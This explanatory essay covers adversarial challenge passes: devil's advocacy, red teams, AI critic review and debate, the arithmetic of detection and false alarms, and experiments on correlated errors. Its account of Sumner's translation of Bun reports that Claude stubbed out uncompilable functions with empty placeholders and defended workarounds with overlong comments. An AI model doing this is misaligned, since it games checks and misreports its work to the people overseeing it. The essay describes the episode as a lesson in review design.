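# Adversarial challenge passes: how well a second reasoner catches errors in human and AI conclusions

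## What is a challenge pass?

A challenge pass is a step in which a second reasoner looks for faults in a conclusion before anyone acts on it. The second reasoner, here called the challenger, may be a person, a team or an AI model. The conclusion may be a medical diagnosis, a business plan, an intelligence estimate or a piece of software. Companies, armies, scientific journals and AI developers use some version of the practice, under many names.

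A challenge pass differs from similar practices because the second reasoner is instructed to find fault. A patient who asks for a second opinion gets a second diagnosis, and the two doctors can agree without either having looked for faults in the first. A vote adds up conclusions without requiring voters to give reasons. An editor usually assumes that a text is broadly sound and improves it. Ordinary expert advice supplies a conclusion rather than challenging an existing one. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a study of strategic decision-making, describes the traditional approach as one in which staff experts analyse a problem and propose a strategy.

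Timing also matters, because an inquiry after a failure may find the same faults but too late to prevent it. A current OpenAI plugin shows both parts of the definition. It runs Codex, OpenAI's AI coding assistant, inside Claude Code, a rival product from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code*, the plugin offers a standard code review and a separate "adversarial review" that targets weaknesses and design decisions. Users can also turn on a setting that stops Claude Code from finalising a change until Codex has reviewed it.

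### Origin

"Devil's advocate" began as a half-joking name for the Promoter of the Faith, a Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, describes his duty as preparing in writing every possible argument against a candidate, even those that might seem slight. Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, gives examples such as natural explanations for alleged miracles and selfish motives for deeds that others took for heroic virtue. The case could not proceed until someone had satisfactorily answered the Promoter's doubts.

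Burtsell and Fanning, who wrote for the same encyclopedia, give different dates for the promoter's office. Fanning dates it to 7 April 1708, under Pope Clement XI. Burtsell gives 1587, under Sixtus V, though in his sentence the date may belong to the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled these cases, and not to the promoter. The work is older than Clement's decree in either case. Burtsell traces the first formal mention of such an officer to a canonisation under Leo X, pope from 1513 to 1521, and reports that in 1631 Urban VIII made any act in the process invalid unless the promoter or a deputy was present. The modern promoter has a milder job. Under the rules John Paul II laid down in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (1983), he chairs the theologians' meeting, votes in it and writes the report, but his listed duties do not include arguing against anyone.

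Other institutions besides the Church have made opposition part of somebody's job. Morck (2008), in *Behavioral finance in corporate governance*, points out that the common law, parliamentary democracy and academia all build in dissent as a check on undue obedience to authority. Citing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, he argues that people are predisposed to defer, which would explain why company directors so seldom ask hard questions. If he is right, an organisation that waits for people to volunteer objections will hear too few of them.

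Management researchers took up the idea at the end of the 1960s. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a company's plan so that managers can reconsider them, and should also suggest better ones. Existing techniques often did neither. He tried his alternative on the strategic planning of a firm called RMK Abrasives. *Assumptional Analysis*, a later paper in the same journal, credits the approach to Mason and C. West Churchman, and tries to make it more systematic by identifying a policy's key assumptions, analysing their effect and then challenging them. By the time Valacich and Schwenk (1995) published *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, researchers had been studying such techniques for more than twenty years.

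### Four design choices

Challenge passes differ mainly in what the challenger sees and has to do, what counts as a valid objection, and who decides afterwards. These choices are unusually easy to observe in AI coding because somebody has to write them down as instructions.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a large case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, and merged the result after eleven days. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, two others attacked it, and a further copy applied the corrections. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so this is an insider's account.)

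Sumner's reviewers received the diff, which is the record of the lines that changed, and none of the reasoning of the copy that wrote them. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides on having one company's coding model check another's, recommends something similar. The reviewer gets the change, the acceptance criteria and read-only access to the code, but not the builder's diagnosis of the problem, on the ground that the diagnosis would anchor the check. However, a challenger who sees only the conclusion cannot point to the bad step that led to it, and may object to something the author has already dealt with. Sumner seems to have relaxed this rule in a trial on three files, where the reviewers had to check the Rust against the behaviour of the Zig original and a written translation guide, which they could hardly have done from the new lines alone. The Promoter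 of the Faith, by contrast, received every document in the case and wrote the questions for witnesses outside Rome.

Sumner told the reviewers to assume the code was wrong and to find out how. In the UT Austin slides, the reviewer's task is to report findings, not praise. Neither arrangement lets the reviewer fix anything, which keeps the pass from turning into editing. If a reviewer quietly fixes whatever looks wrong, nobody else can weigh the objection, and a mistaken fix goes in as easily as a good one.

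The standard for a valid objection can be very low, as it was in Rome, where even a slight argument had to go into the file. The standard is higher in the UT Austin protocol, where each finding belongs to a fixed class (a wrong premise, a concrete defect, or a problem outside the builder's workspace) and has a severity, from a "blocker" that must be resolved to a "nit" that only needs to be acknowledged. Sumner changed his standard halfway through, after Claude began replacing functions that would not compile with empty placeholders and defending its workarounds in suspiciously long comments. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. A higher standard saves the author from answering trivial complaints, but it may exclude a real problem that the challenger cannot yet prove.

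Somebody must then decide what to do with the objections. If the challenger makes the final decision, it has a veto, but leaving the decision to the author risks losing valid objections. In the UT Austin protocol, the builder answers every finding exactly once and may dispute it with evidence, which the reviewer checks in the next round. The number of rounds is limited, and any blocker still unresolved at the limit goes to a human with the exact disagreement spelled out. Reaching the limit does not count as approval. In Sumner's workflow, a separate copy of Claude applied the reviewers' suggestions, while Sumner watched the outputs, adjusted the instructions and made the final decision to merge.

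### The main forms

In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the favoured plan, whatever they believe. In the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, a short guide to the method, the appointed critic studies the plan for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies, then either writes a report or confronts the plan's advocate in front of the key decision-makers. Critics of the method usually object to the role being assigned. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, argues that devil's advocates have little to gain from pressing hard, often don't, and are a poor substitute for people who really disagree.

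In dialectical inquiry, the challenger builds a full counter-plan on assumptions opposite to those behind the favoured plan. The challenger therefore needs to see those assumptions as well as the proposal, and decision-makers can compare the two plans. Cosier, a management researcher, regards the counter-plan as the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy, which requires no alternative. Cosier suggests that decision-makers may be able to get the benefits of examining assumptions without the extra work of building a counter-plan.

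In a premortem, the team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The participants already know the plan and the reasoning behind it, they can raise any plausible cause of failure, and the project leader decides what to change. A premortem only loosely involves a second reasoner, because the challengers are often the planners themselves in a different frame of mind.

A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan, a system or a judgement from an opponent's point of view. It may start with full inside knowledge or with only what a real opponent could learn. The team's most convincing objection to a computer system is a successful break-in, but the team can only argue against a judgement. The target's owner then decides what to repair.

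Peer review is only partly a challenge pass. Reviewers for a scientific journal read the finished paper, including its methods and argument, and look for errors, but they also judge whether the work is interesting enough to publish. An editor weighs their reports and decides.

In review by a critic model, an AI model reads an answer or a piece of code and lists possible errors. It may or may not have access to the reasoning behind the work. A person, the original model or a third model then accepts or rejects each item, as in Sumner's translation of Bun.

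In AI debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Each debater sees and attacks the other's arguments, and an objection counts only to the extent that it persuades the judge. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once a debater points it out.

### How to measure a challenge pass

Suppose a couple plan a holiday with twenty bookings, five of which contain a mistake. Before they pay, they ask a friend to go through the list and find what is wrong. She objects to six bookings. She is right about four of them, and the other two were fine.

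Her detection rate, or recall, is the share of the real errors that she found, which is four out of five. Her precision is the share of her objections that were right, which is four out of six. The two mistaken objections are false alarms. Raising one of these rates can lower the other. If she had objected to all twenty bookings, she would have found every error, but her precision would have been only one in four, and the couple would not have learned which bookings to change.

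She missed that the ferry does not run on Sundays. She and the couple all assumed that ferries run every day, so none of them checked. If she regularly overlooks timetables, that is a blind spot. If she and the couple make mistakes on the same bookings more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, their errors are correlated. If she had instead noticed the problem and kept quiet to avoid spoiling the mood, a count of her objections would have been the same.

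The couple's response needs a separate measure: the share of decisions that change for the better and the share that change for the worse. Suppose they correct three of the four real mistakes their friend caught, ignore her warning about the fourth, and cancel a good train ticket because of a false alarm. Three of the twenty bookings are now better and one is worse, so the couple have gone from five mistakes to three.

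Precision is the easier figure to obtain because someone can check each objection. In the UT Austin slides' worked example, a reviewer raises three findings about a program that mixes up different customers' data. The builder accepts two and refutes the third, a complaint about a missing test, by pointing to a test that already covers the case, so two of the three objections hold up. The reviewer's detection rate remains unknown because nobody has said how many faults the program contained. To measure detection rate, researchers often use an inserted-error test, in which they plant known errors in a piece of work and count how many the reviewer finds.

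Sumner's case has the same gap on a much larger scale. He shows three of the "many" bugs that the reviewers caught before the merge, all in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one, the program handed a piece of memory to a library for later use and then freed it at once. He also reports 19 known regressions after the merge, all since fixed, in which something that worked in the old version broke in the new one. These regressions got past the compiler and the tests as well as the reviewers, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate for the reviewers alone. After two reviewers had gone over every line, the translated code still produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and 972 test files were failing at the start of the automated test runs.

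Most of the regressions that survived came from code that reads the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One line performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a built-in check that something is true. Zig ran the step in every version of the program, but Rust removed the whole line from the version users receive. The copy of Claude that wrote the Rust had reproduced the line faithfully, so anyone who compared it with the original would have found a match.

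## When can a second check catch what the first one missed?

A second check helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose an insurer has approved or denied 100 claims, and 20 of those decisions are wrong. A challenger reviews all 100 and objects to 10 of the wrong decisions (half) and 8 of the 80 correct ones (10%). If the insurer reverses every decision she objects to, it corrects 10 errors and makes 8 new ones, which leaves 18 wrong decisions instead of 20.

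Now suppose that an objection counts only if it comes with evidence, such as a document that contradicts the decision. The challenger has to drop a few correct hunches, so her detection rate falls to 40%. But she also has to drop most of her mistaken hunches, and she now objects to only 2% of the sound decisions. On average, the insurer corrects 8 mistakes and makes 1.6 new ones, which leaves 13.6 mistakes. The insurer does much better even though the challenger finds fewer errors, because there are four sound decisions for every wrong one. Each extra percentage point of false alarms therefore cancels the benefit of four extra points of detection.

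### The break-even condition

Let e be the share of conclusions that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound conclusions that the challenger objects to. For each conclusion she checks, she corrects e × d errors on average and introduces (1 − e) × f. If every objection reverses the answer, the number of errors falls only when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Without the evidence rule, the insurer's challenger objects correctly in 10% of cases and wrongly in 8%. With the rule, those rates fall to 8% and 1.6%. The challenger corrects more errors than it introduces if more than half of its objections are right. That share is 56% (10 out of 18) without the rule and 83% with it.

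The quality of the original work matters as much as the challenger's skill. If the same challenger, without the evidence rule, reviews a batch in which only 5 of the 100 decisions are wrong, she corrects 2.5 of them and spoils 9.5 sound ones, so the errors rise from 5 to 12. Rearranging the condition shows that the pass reduces errors only when e is greater than f ÷ (d + f), which is about 17% for her without the rule and just under 5% with it. A pass that reduces errors when the first round of work is careless can add them as that work improves, even if the challenger's skill stays the same.

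So far a corrected decision and a spoiled one have counted equally. Let G be what the insurer gains by correcting a wrong decision, L what it loses by overturning a sound one, and c the cost of checking one decision, including the time someone spends reading objections. The pass is then worth running when

e × d × G > (1 − e) × f × L + c

If G and L are both £1,000, the pass without the evidence rule saves £2,000 over the 100 claims, so the insurer should pay at most £20 a claim for it. With the rule, the limit is £64, though the challenger will presumably need longer to gather her evidence. If overturning a sound decision costs £1,500, perhaps because customers sue, the pass without the rule loses money even if the challenger is unpaid. But in an aircraft inspection, a missed crack can kill hundreds of people while a false alarm delays a flight, so an inspector may be well worth having even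 if nine in ten of her objections are wrong.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, derive a similar threshold for AI systems that act on guesses about what their teammates want. If acting on a wrong guess loses as much as acting on a right one gains, the guesses must be right more than half the time. If it loses three times as much, they must be right more than 75% of the time. Similarly, the share of a challenge pass's objections that are right must exceed L ÷ (G + L), where L is the loss from acting on a wrong objection and G is the gain from acting on a right one. This leaves out the resources the check itself uses. No single detection rate or precision is good enough in general, because the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

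An insurer can also keep the challenger's 18 unsupported objections and have a manager judge them. Suppose the manager accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 2 of the 8 wrong ones. The errors would fall to 13, slightly fewer than under the evidence rule. This works only if the manager can tell good objections from bad ones, which may be as hard as deciding the claims themselves.

### Misses in common

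The calculation treats the detection rate as a fixed property of the challenger. In practice it depends on whose errors she is looking for. If she and the first reasoner think alike, she may find most of the errors that people make in general but very few of the first reasoner's.

If two checkers each miss 20 of the 100 errors in a document, the number that survive both checks depends on how much their misses overlap. If their misses are independent, the second checker overlooks 20% of the 20 errors the first one left, and 4 survive. If they miss the same errors, all 20 survive and the second check adds nothing. Each checker's individual record is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from those records whether the second check will help.

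Using the same figures, Beaumaster and Schrater point out that shared errors are sometimes an advantage. If a job fails whenever either of two people is wrong, and each is wrong 20% of the time, it fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent and only 20% when they coincide. The same applies to false alarms when a single objection is enough to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the insurer has no evidence rule and hires a second challenger who is as good as the first and works independently. Together they find 75% of the errors, which is 15, but they also object to 19% of the sound decisions, which is about 15. The insurer ends up with 20.2 wrong decisions, slightly more than with no checking at all. With the evidence rule, adding the second challenger cuts the errors from 13.6 to about 10.4.

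The ideal pair of challengers would therefore miss different errors and raise the same false alarms. An organisation can limit false alarms by asking for evidence. It has much less control over what the challengers miss, and the obvious precaution of keeping them apart is less effective than it seems.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. This is a vote rather than a challenge pass, since the versions are not used to criticize one another, but both methods are less useful when separate reasoners go wrong together. Software engineers therefore had a practical reason to find out how often that happens. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that cost was a major obstacle, since N programs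 cost about N times as much as one. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

Advocates of running more than one version of a program calculated reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case once in a million. Real systems already used more than one version by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separate programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways ran two in the Gothenburg area, where signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

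Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as multiplying their failure rates assumes, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers drew a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the 241 results that each program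 produced per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. Yet at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

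About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but not on a machine with limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student handled an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. The researchers judged that the specification did not cause any of the common faults. A shared classroom was not the cause either, since in their preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other people.

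Programs can share a mistake but rarely fail on the same case. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. So a team that wants to know whether two reviewers have the same blind spots has to give them the same cases and see which ones they both get wrong, not just ask them how they think.

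Knight and Leveson were replying to a campaign of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They quote critics who dismissed the programs as classroom work, produced by a casual process with too little testing, from a specification of only six pages. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In his own group's experiment with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

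The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Counting identical faults reveals little about joint failures, and the UCLA experiment had published no failure rates. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had rejected independence too, in an experiment with 20 programs. The complaint that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, but it applies to both sides because all of these experiments used students. Knight and Leveson doubt that professionals would have made more independent errors, and suggest that students' errors may well be more random.

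The wider dispute was about whether N-version programming was worth doing, and Knight and Leveson's experiment supports the method more than the experiment's reputation suggests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that people often cite the finding that the programs did not fail independently as a reason to avoid the method, and leave out the other results. Knight and Leveson had also calculated how their programs would have done in groups of three with a majority vote. The average failure rate fell from 0.07% for a single program to 0.004% for a trio. Some trios were considerably worse than some single programs, so the average did not guarantee an improvement for any particular system. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their problem and that it might or might not fail for others.

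### Why separate work still produces shared misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how people who never communicate can still fail together. Their subject is programs, but the argument carries over to checkers. Give every error a difficulty, which is the share of all possible checkers who would miss it. Now pick two checkers at random and have them work separately. If an error's difficulty is 0.8, the chance that they both miss it is 0.8 × 0.8. For any one error, then, the checkers really are independent. But difficulty varies from one error to another, and the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average:

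chance of a joint miss = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose 80 of the 100 errors in a document are easy, and 5% of checkers would miss each one, while the other 20 are hard, and 80% would miss each one. The average difficulty is 0.20, so a typical checker misses 20 errors, as before. The variance is 0.09, so two checkers will both miss 0.04 + 0.09, or 13% of the errors. That is more than three times the 4% we get by multiplying their average miss rates. Each additional checker helps less than the one before.

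| Number of checkers | Errors that all of them miss, if every error is equally hard | Errors that all of them miss, with 80 easy and 20 hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 8.2% |

An error that the first checker misses is more likely to be a hard one. Of the 20 errors she leaves behind, 16 on average come from the hard group. A second checker who misses only 20% of errors in general will miss 65% of those 20, because the first check has already removed most of the easy errors. Knight and Leveson suspected that ordinary testing had a similar effect on their programs, catching one-off slips but leaving common misconceptions in place.

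The variance matters most when misses are rare, because the squared average is then tiny. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give a small invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of cases. Multiplying the failure rates gives about 0.003% for two programs both failing, but in the example both fail on 0.37% of cases, more than a hundred times as many. Eckhardt and Lee calculate an example in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 and no input defeats more than a tenth of programmers. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but here it cuts the rate by about two. Reaching one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

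They also show that a majority vote can increase errors. If 60% of programmers get a type of input wrong, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority. A challenge pass has an advantage here because one challenger who sees the problem can raise it, even if everyone else missed it. But if one objection is enough, every challenger's false alarms also get through, as the insurer's two challengers showed.

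Two reasoners would miss errors independently only if every error were equally hard to find, which is not true of any real document, program or medical file. Hiding the first reasoner's thinking from the challenger, as Sumner did in the translation of Bun, can stop one person's reasoning from influencing the other's, but it doesn't help with errors that most people would miss. Beaumaster and Schrater find the same pattern in copies of a single language model, which fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

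### Checkers who work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the two checkers come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other on average. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that restriction. Their programmers use different methods, and each method has its own pattern of easy and hard cases. The formula for a joint miss becomes

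chance of a joint miss = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same errors are hard for both methods. It is negative if the errors that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer errors than two independent checkers would. In the earlier document with 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, a second checker using a different method might miss only 5% of the 20 errors that are hard for the first, but about 24% of the other 80. She would still miss 20% overall, but together they would miss 1.75% of the errors, compared with 4% under independence and 13% for two checkers who share a method.

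Whether such pairs exist is an empirical question. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) call better-than-independent results unlikely when people write whole programs, but more plausible when people look for faults. They use an experiment in which researchers trained some students to check simulated railway-signalling software by reading the code and others to test it by running it. Each student looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The faults were all taken from ones that had turned up at real signalling contractors. After some exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained.

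The testers and code checkers were about equally good overall but missed very different faults. In the second program, one fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers, and another by 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate that, in this program, two code checkers would both miss 25.3% of the faults and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would miss only 17.9%. That is lower than the 21.7% expected if the tester's and checker's misses were independent. In the first program, the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% expected under independence but still less than two people with the same training. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are calculated for hypothetical pairs and rest on eight faults per program.

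Part of the difference came from one recognisable kind of fault, involving the labels that tell the system which route a train may take over a stretch of track. Code checkers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%. For the other faults, code checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. A manager who knew this could save time by sending the route labels to the testers.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two methods do equally well when a team uses each of them twice, using each once does better, unless the same errors are equally hard for both methods to catch. Choosing a challenger who works differently from the first reasoner helps only if the challenger is reasonably good overall, or good at catching the errors the first reasoner tends to miss. For example, a checker who misses 10% of every kind of error leaves 1% when paired with a copy of herself working separately, but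 6% when paired with someone who misses 60% of every kind.

### How a team can measure its own pass

A team can't look up the difficulty of the errors in a new piece of work. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that estimating it for software would take a large number of independently written programs, which a team doesn't have. But a team can use fairly simple tools to measure how its own challengers perform.

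An inserted-error test estimates the detection rate. Someone who takes no part in the review plants a known number of errors, say 50, in a batch of finished work and keeps a list of them. The challenger reviews the batch as usual, without knowing how many errors it contains and preferably without knowing that it is a test, since people look harder when they expect to find something. If the challenger objects to unaltered material, a person has to investigate, because the objection may be a false alarm or may point to a real error that everyone missed. Afterwards the organiser removes the planted errors, a step that is easy to forget.

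Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a challenger catches. A challenger who finds 8 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. If she finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. A team can't judge whether a reviewer would notice a false premise from her success with misspelled names, which is why the railway researchers used faults from the field. But people can only plant errors they can think of. If the whole team wrongly believes that ferries run on Sundays, nobody will plant that error. It is better to test with errors that customers, outsiders or events exposed only after the team had approved the work, because the team is known to have missed them.

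The same test can measure shared misses. Suppose two challengers separately review the same 50 planted errors and each misses 10. If their misses were independent, they would have about 2 in common. If they have 7 in common, the second challenger catches only 3 of the 10 errors the first one missed, even though each catches 80% alone. The team can then try replacing one of them with someone who uses a different method and see whether the number of shared misses falls.

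Even this approach stops working when the stakes are very high. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in a thousand requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and one in ten thousand requires about 46,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. A team that multiplies two small miss rates to get a tiny one is usually making a claim it could never check.

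Capture-recapture estimates how many errors remain without planting any. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real errors in a report and another, working separately, finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If she finds half of all the errors, her 10 are half of the total, which is 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6. The reviewers have found 16 different errors between them, so an estimated 4 remain.

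The team should first remove false alarms from both lists, because two people's mistaken objections will seldom match and would push the estimate up. A disagreement about whether two comments describe the same error can also change the estimate noticeably, since it would be 24 with an overlap of 5 and 17 with an overlap of 7.

The method's main weakness, common to all the mathematics of second checks, is that it gives the right total only if the reviewers' findings are independent. Suppose the report contains 30 errors, and 10 of them are of a kind that neither reviewer can see. Those 10 appear on neither list and don't affect the overlap, so the estimate is still 20. The team believes that 4 errors remain when there are 14.

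This can happen even when neither checker is completely blind to the hard errors. In the document with 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, two similar checkers would each find 80 errors, with 73 in common. The estimated total is 80 × 80 ÷ 73, or about 88. Together they would have found 87, so they would conclude that about one error was left, when there were actually 13. A large overlap between two reviewers can mean that they found nearly everything or that they both found the easy errors, and you can't tell which from the lists alone.

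## Do devil's advocates and premortems improve human decisions?

Graders usually rate a group's written recommendations higher when the group has used a devil's advocate. But colleagues who really disagree do more to make a group consider other views than someone playing a part. Premortems make planners less confident and help them list more possible problems, though few researchers have checked whether those problems are the right ones. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that intelligence services use to test rival explanations, has mostly failed to improve judgement in controlled experiments.

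### Devil's advocates in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, people read about a company with a problem and recommend a strategy. Some work with a devil's advocate or follow a dialectical inquiry, which includes a full counter-plan. Others talk until they agree, or receive an expert's analysis that nobody challenges. Participants sometimes cannot argue with the challenger, as in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, where they received the material in writing or on videotape.

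Nobody can know which strategy would have saved an invented company, so raters read each recommendation, and often the assumptions behind it, and score its quality. These scores are a reasonable substitute for a known outcome, but they may favour groups whose plans were challenged. Those groups will probably mention more risks and alternatives in their reports, and raters could reward them for thoroughness even if their choices are no better.

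*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than groups seeking consensus. Members of the consensus groups enjoyed themselves more and were more willing to accept the decision and work together again. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that the two conflict-based methods also outperformed consensus among fast-advancing middle managers doing strategic planning, so the advantage is not limited to students.

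In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared the quality of each group's work with the average for its individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry significantly beat that average, and consensus groups did not. On their account, a challenge helps mainly by getting more out of what the members already know. However, a group can beat its members' average and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

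Findings conflict on which of the two methods is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* found the reverse with 25 groups, though the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce a plan. Schwenk's (1989) *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* pooled the strategic management studies statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. The difference between the methods is unlikely to be large, since the answer depends on how reviewers combine the studies.

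There is stronger evidence that having a devil's advocate is better than having none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite another review by Schwenk, from 1990, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk later found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using either dialectical inquiry or plain expert advice. Groups that worked by computer also considered more alternatives than groups that met face to face, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. These results give some support to Cosier's suggestion that decision-makers can do without the extra work of building a counter-plan.

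A forecast, unlike a business strategy, has a correct answer. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes an experiment in which Janet Sniezek asked groups of five students to predict the next month's sales at a campus shop. She averaged each group's separate estimates, then had the group revise the average by one of four methods. Some groups had to think of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than the average, which is a mild form of challenge. This reduced their error by 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for ordinary discussion and 2.3% for several rounds of anonymous estimates.

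The groups that did best reduced error by 7.5% by picking their most capable member and submitting that person's estimate. They would have done better still with the estimates those members made before the discussion. Afterwards, the chosen members moved towards the group's average, and their error rose by 8.5%. Collecting arguments on both sides improved accuracy very little in this study. Sniezek warned that the groups were small and that she had tested the methods only on sales forecasts, with undergraduates.

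### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate can be right and still fail to convince, because everyone knows the role required her to object. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by giving a sincere dissenter and an assigned one the same arguments. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant exchanged views on a compensation case with several others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. She learned from the first ballot that two of the others also preferred a low payment. In one condition, another of them, B, agreed as well. In the other conditions, B argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

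Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for the view they already held. The same words from a sincere dissenter did more to make people reconsider. If that pattern holds elsewhere, assigning a devil's advocate can leave a team better prepared to defend a mistaken view.

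The participants might have assumed that the advocate privately agreed with them. In a follow-up experiment published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues therefore varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. Some knew that it matched the assigned argument, some knew that it didn't, and some knew nothing about it. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate, including the one known to believe her assigned argument. Apparently, people discount an objection when they know somebody asked for it, even if it is also sincere.

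Nemeth's compensation case had no correct answer, so her experiments show how people think after a challenge but not whether they make fewer errors. Because the scripts were identical, the experiments also exclude the half-heartedness that critics complain of in real devil's advocates. Real devil's advocates could therefore do worse than Nemeth's.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real dissent with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers asked participants which option they preferred, then put them in groups of three. In some groups, all three members preferred the same option, and in others, one member disagreed. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from looking mainly for information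 that supported their favoured option, partly because it made the groups less confident.

A manager can't order people to disagree sincerely, but she can ask for everyone's opinion before the meeting, as these researchers did. If a possible reviewer already thinks the plan is wrong, she can choose that person to challenge it instead of someone who likes it. This method fails when nobody has doubts, which may be when a challenge is most needed.

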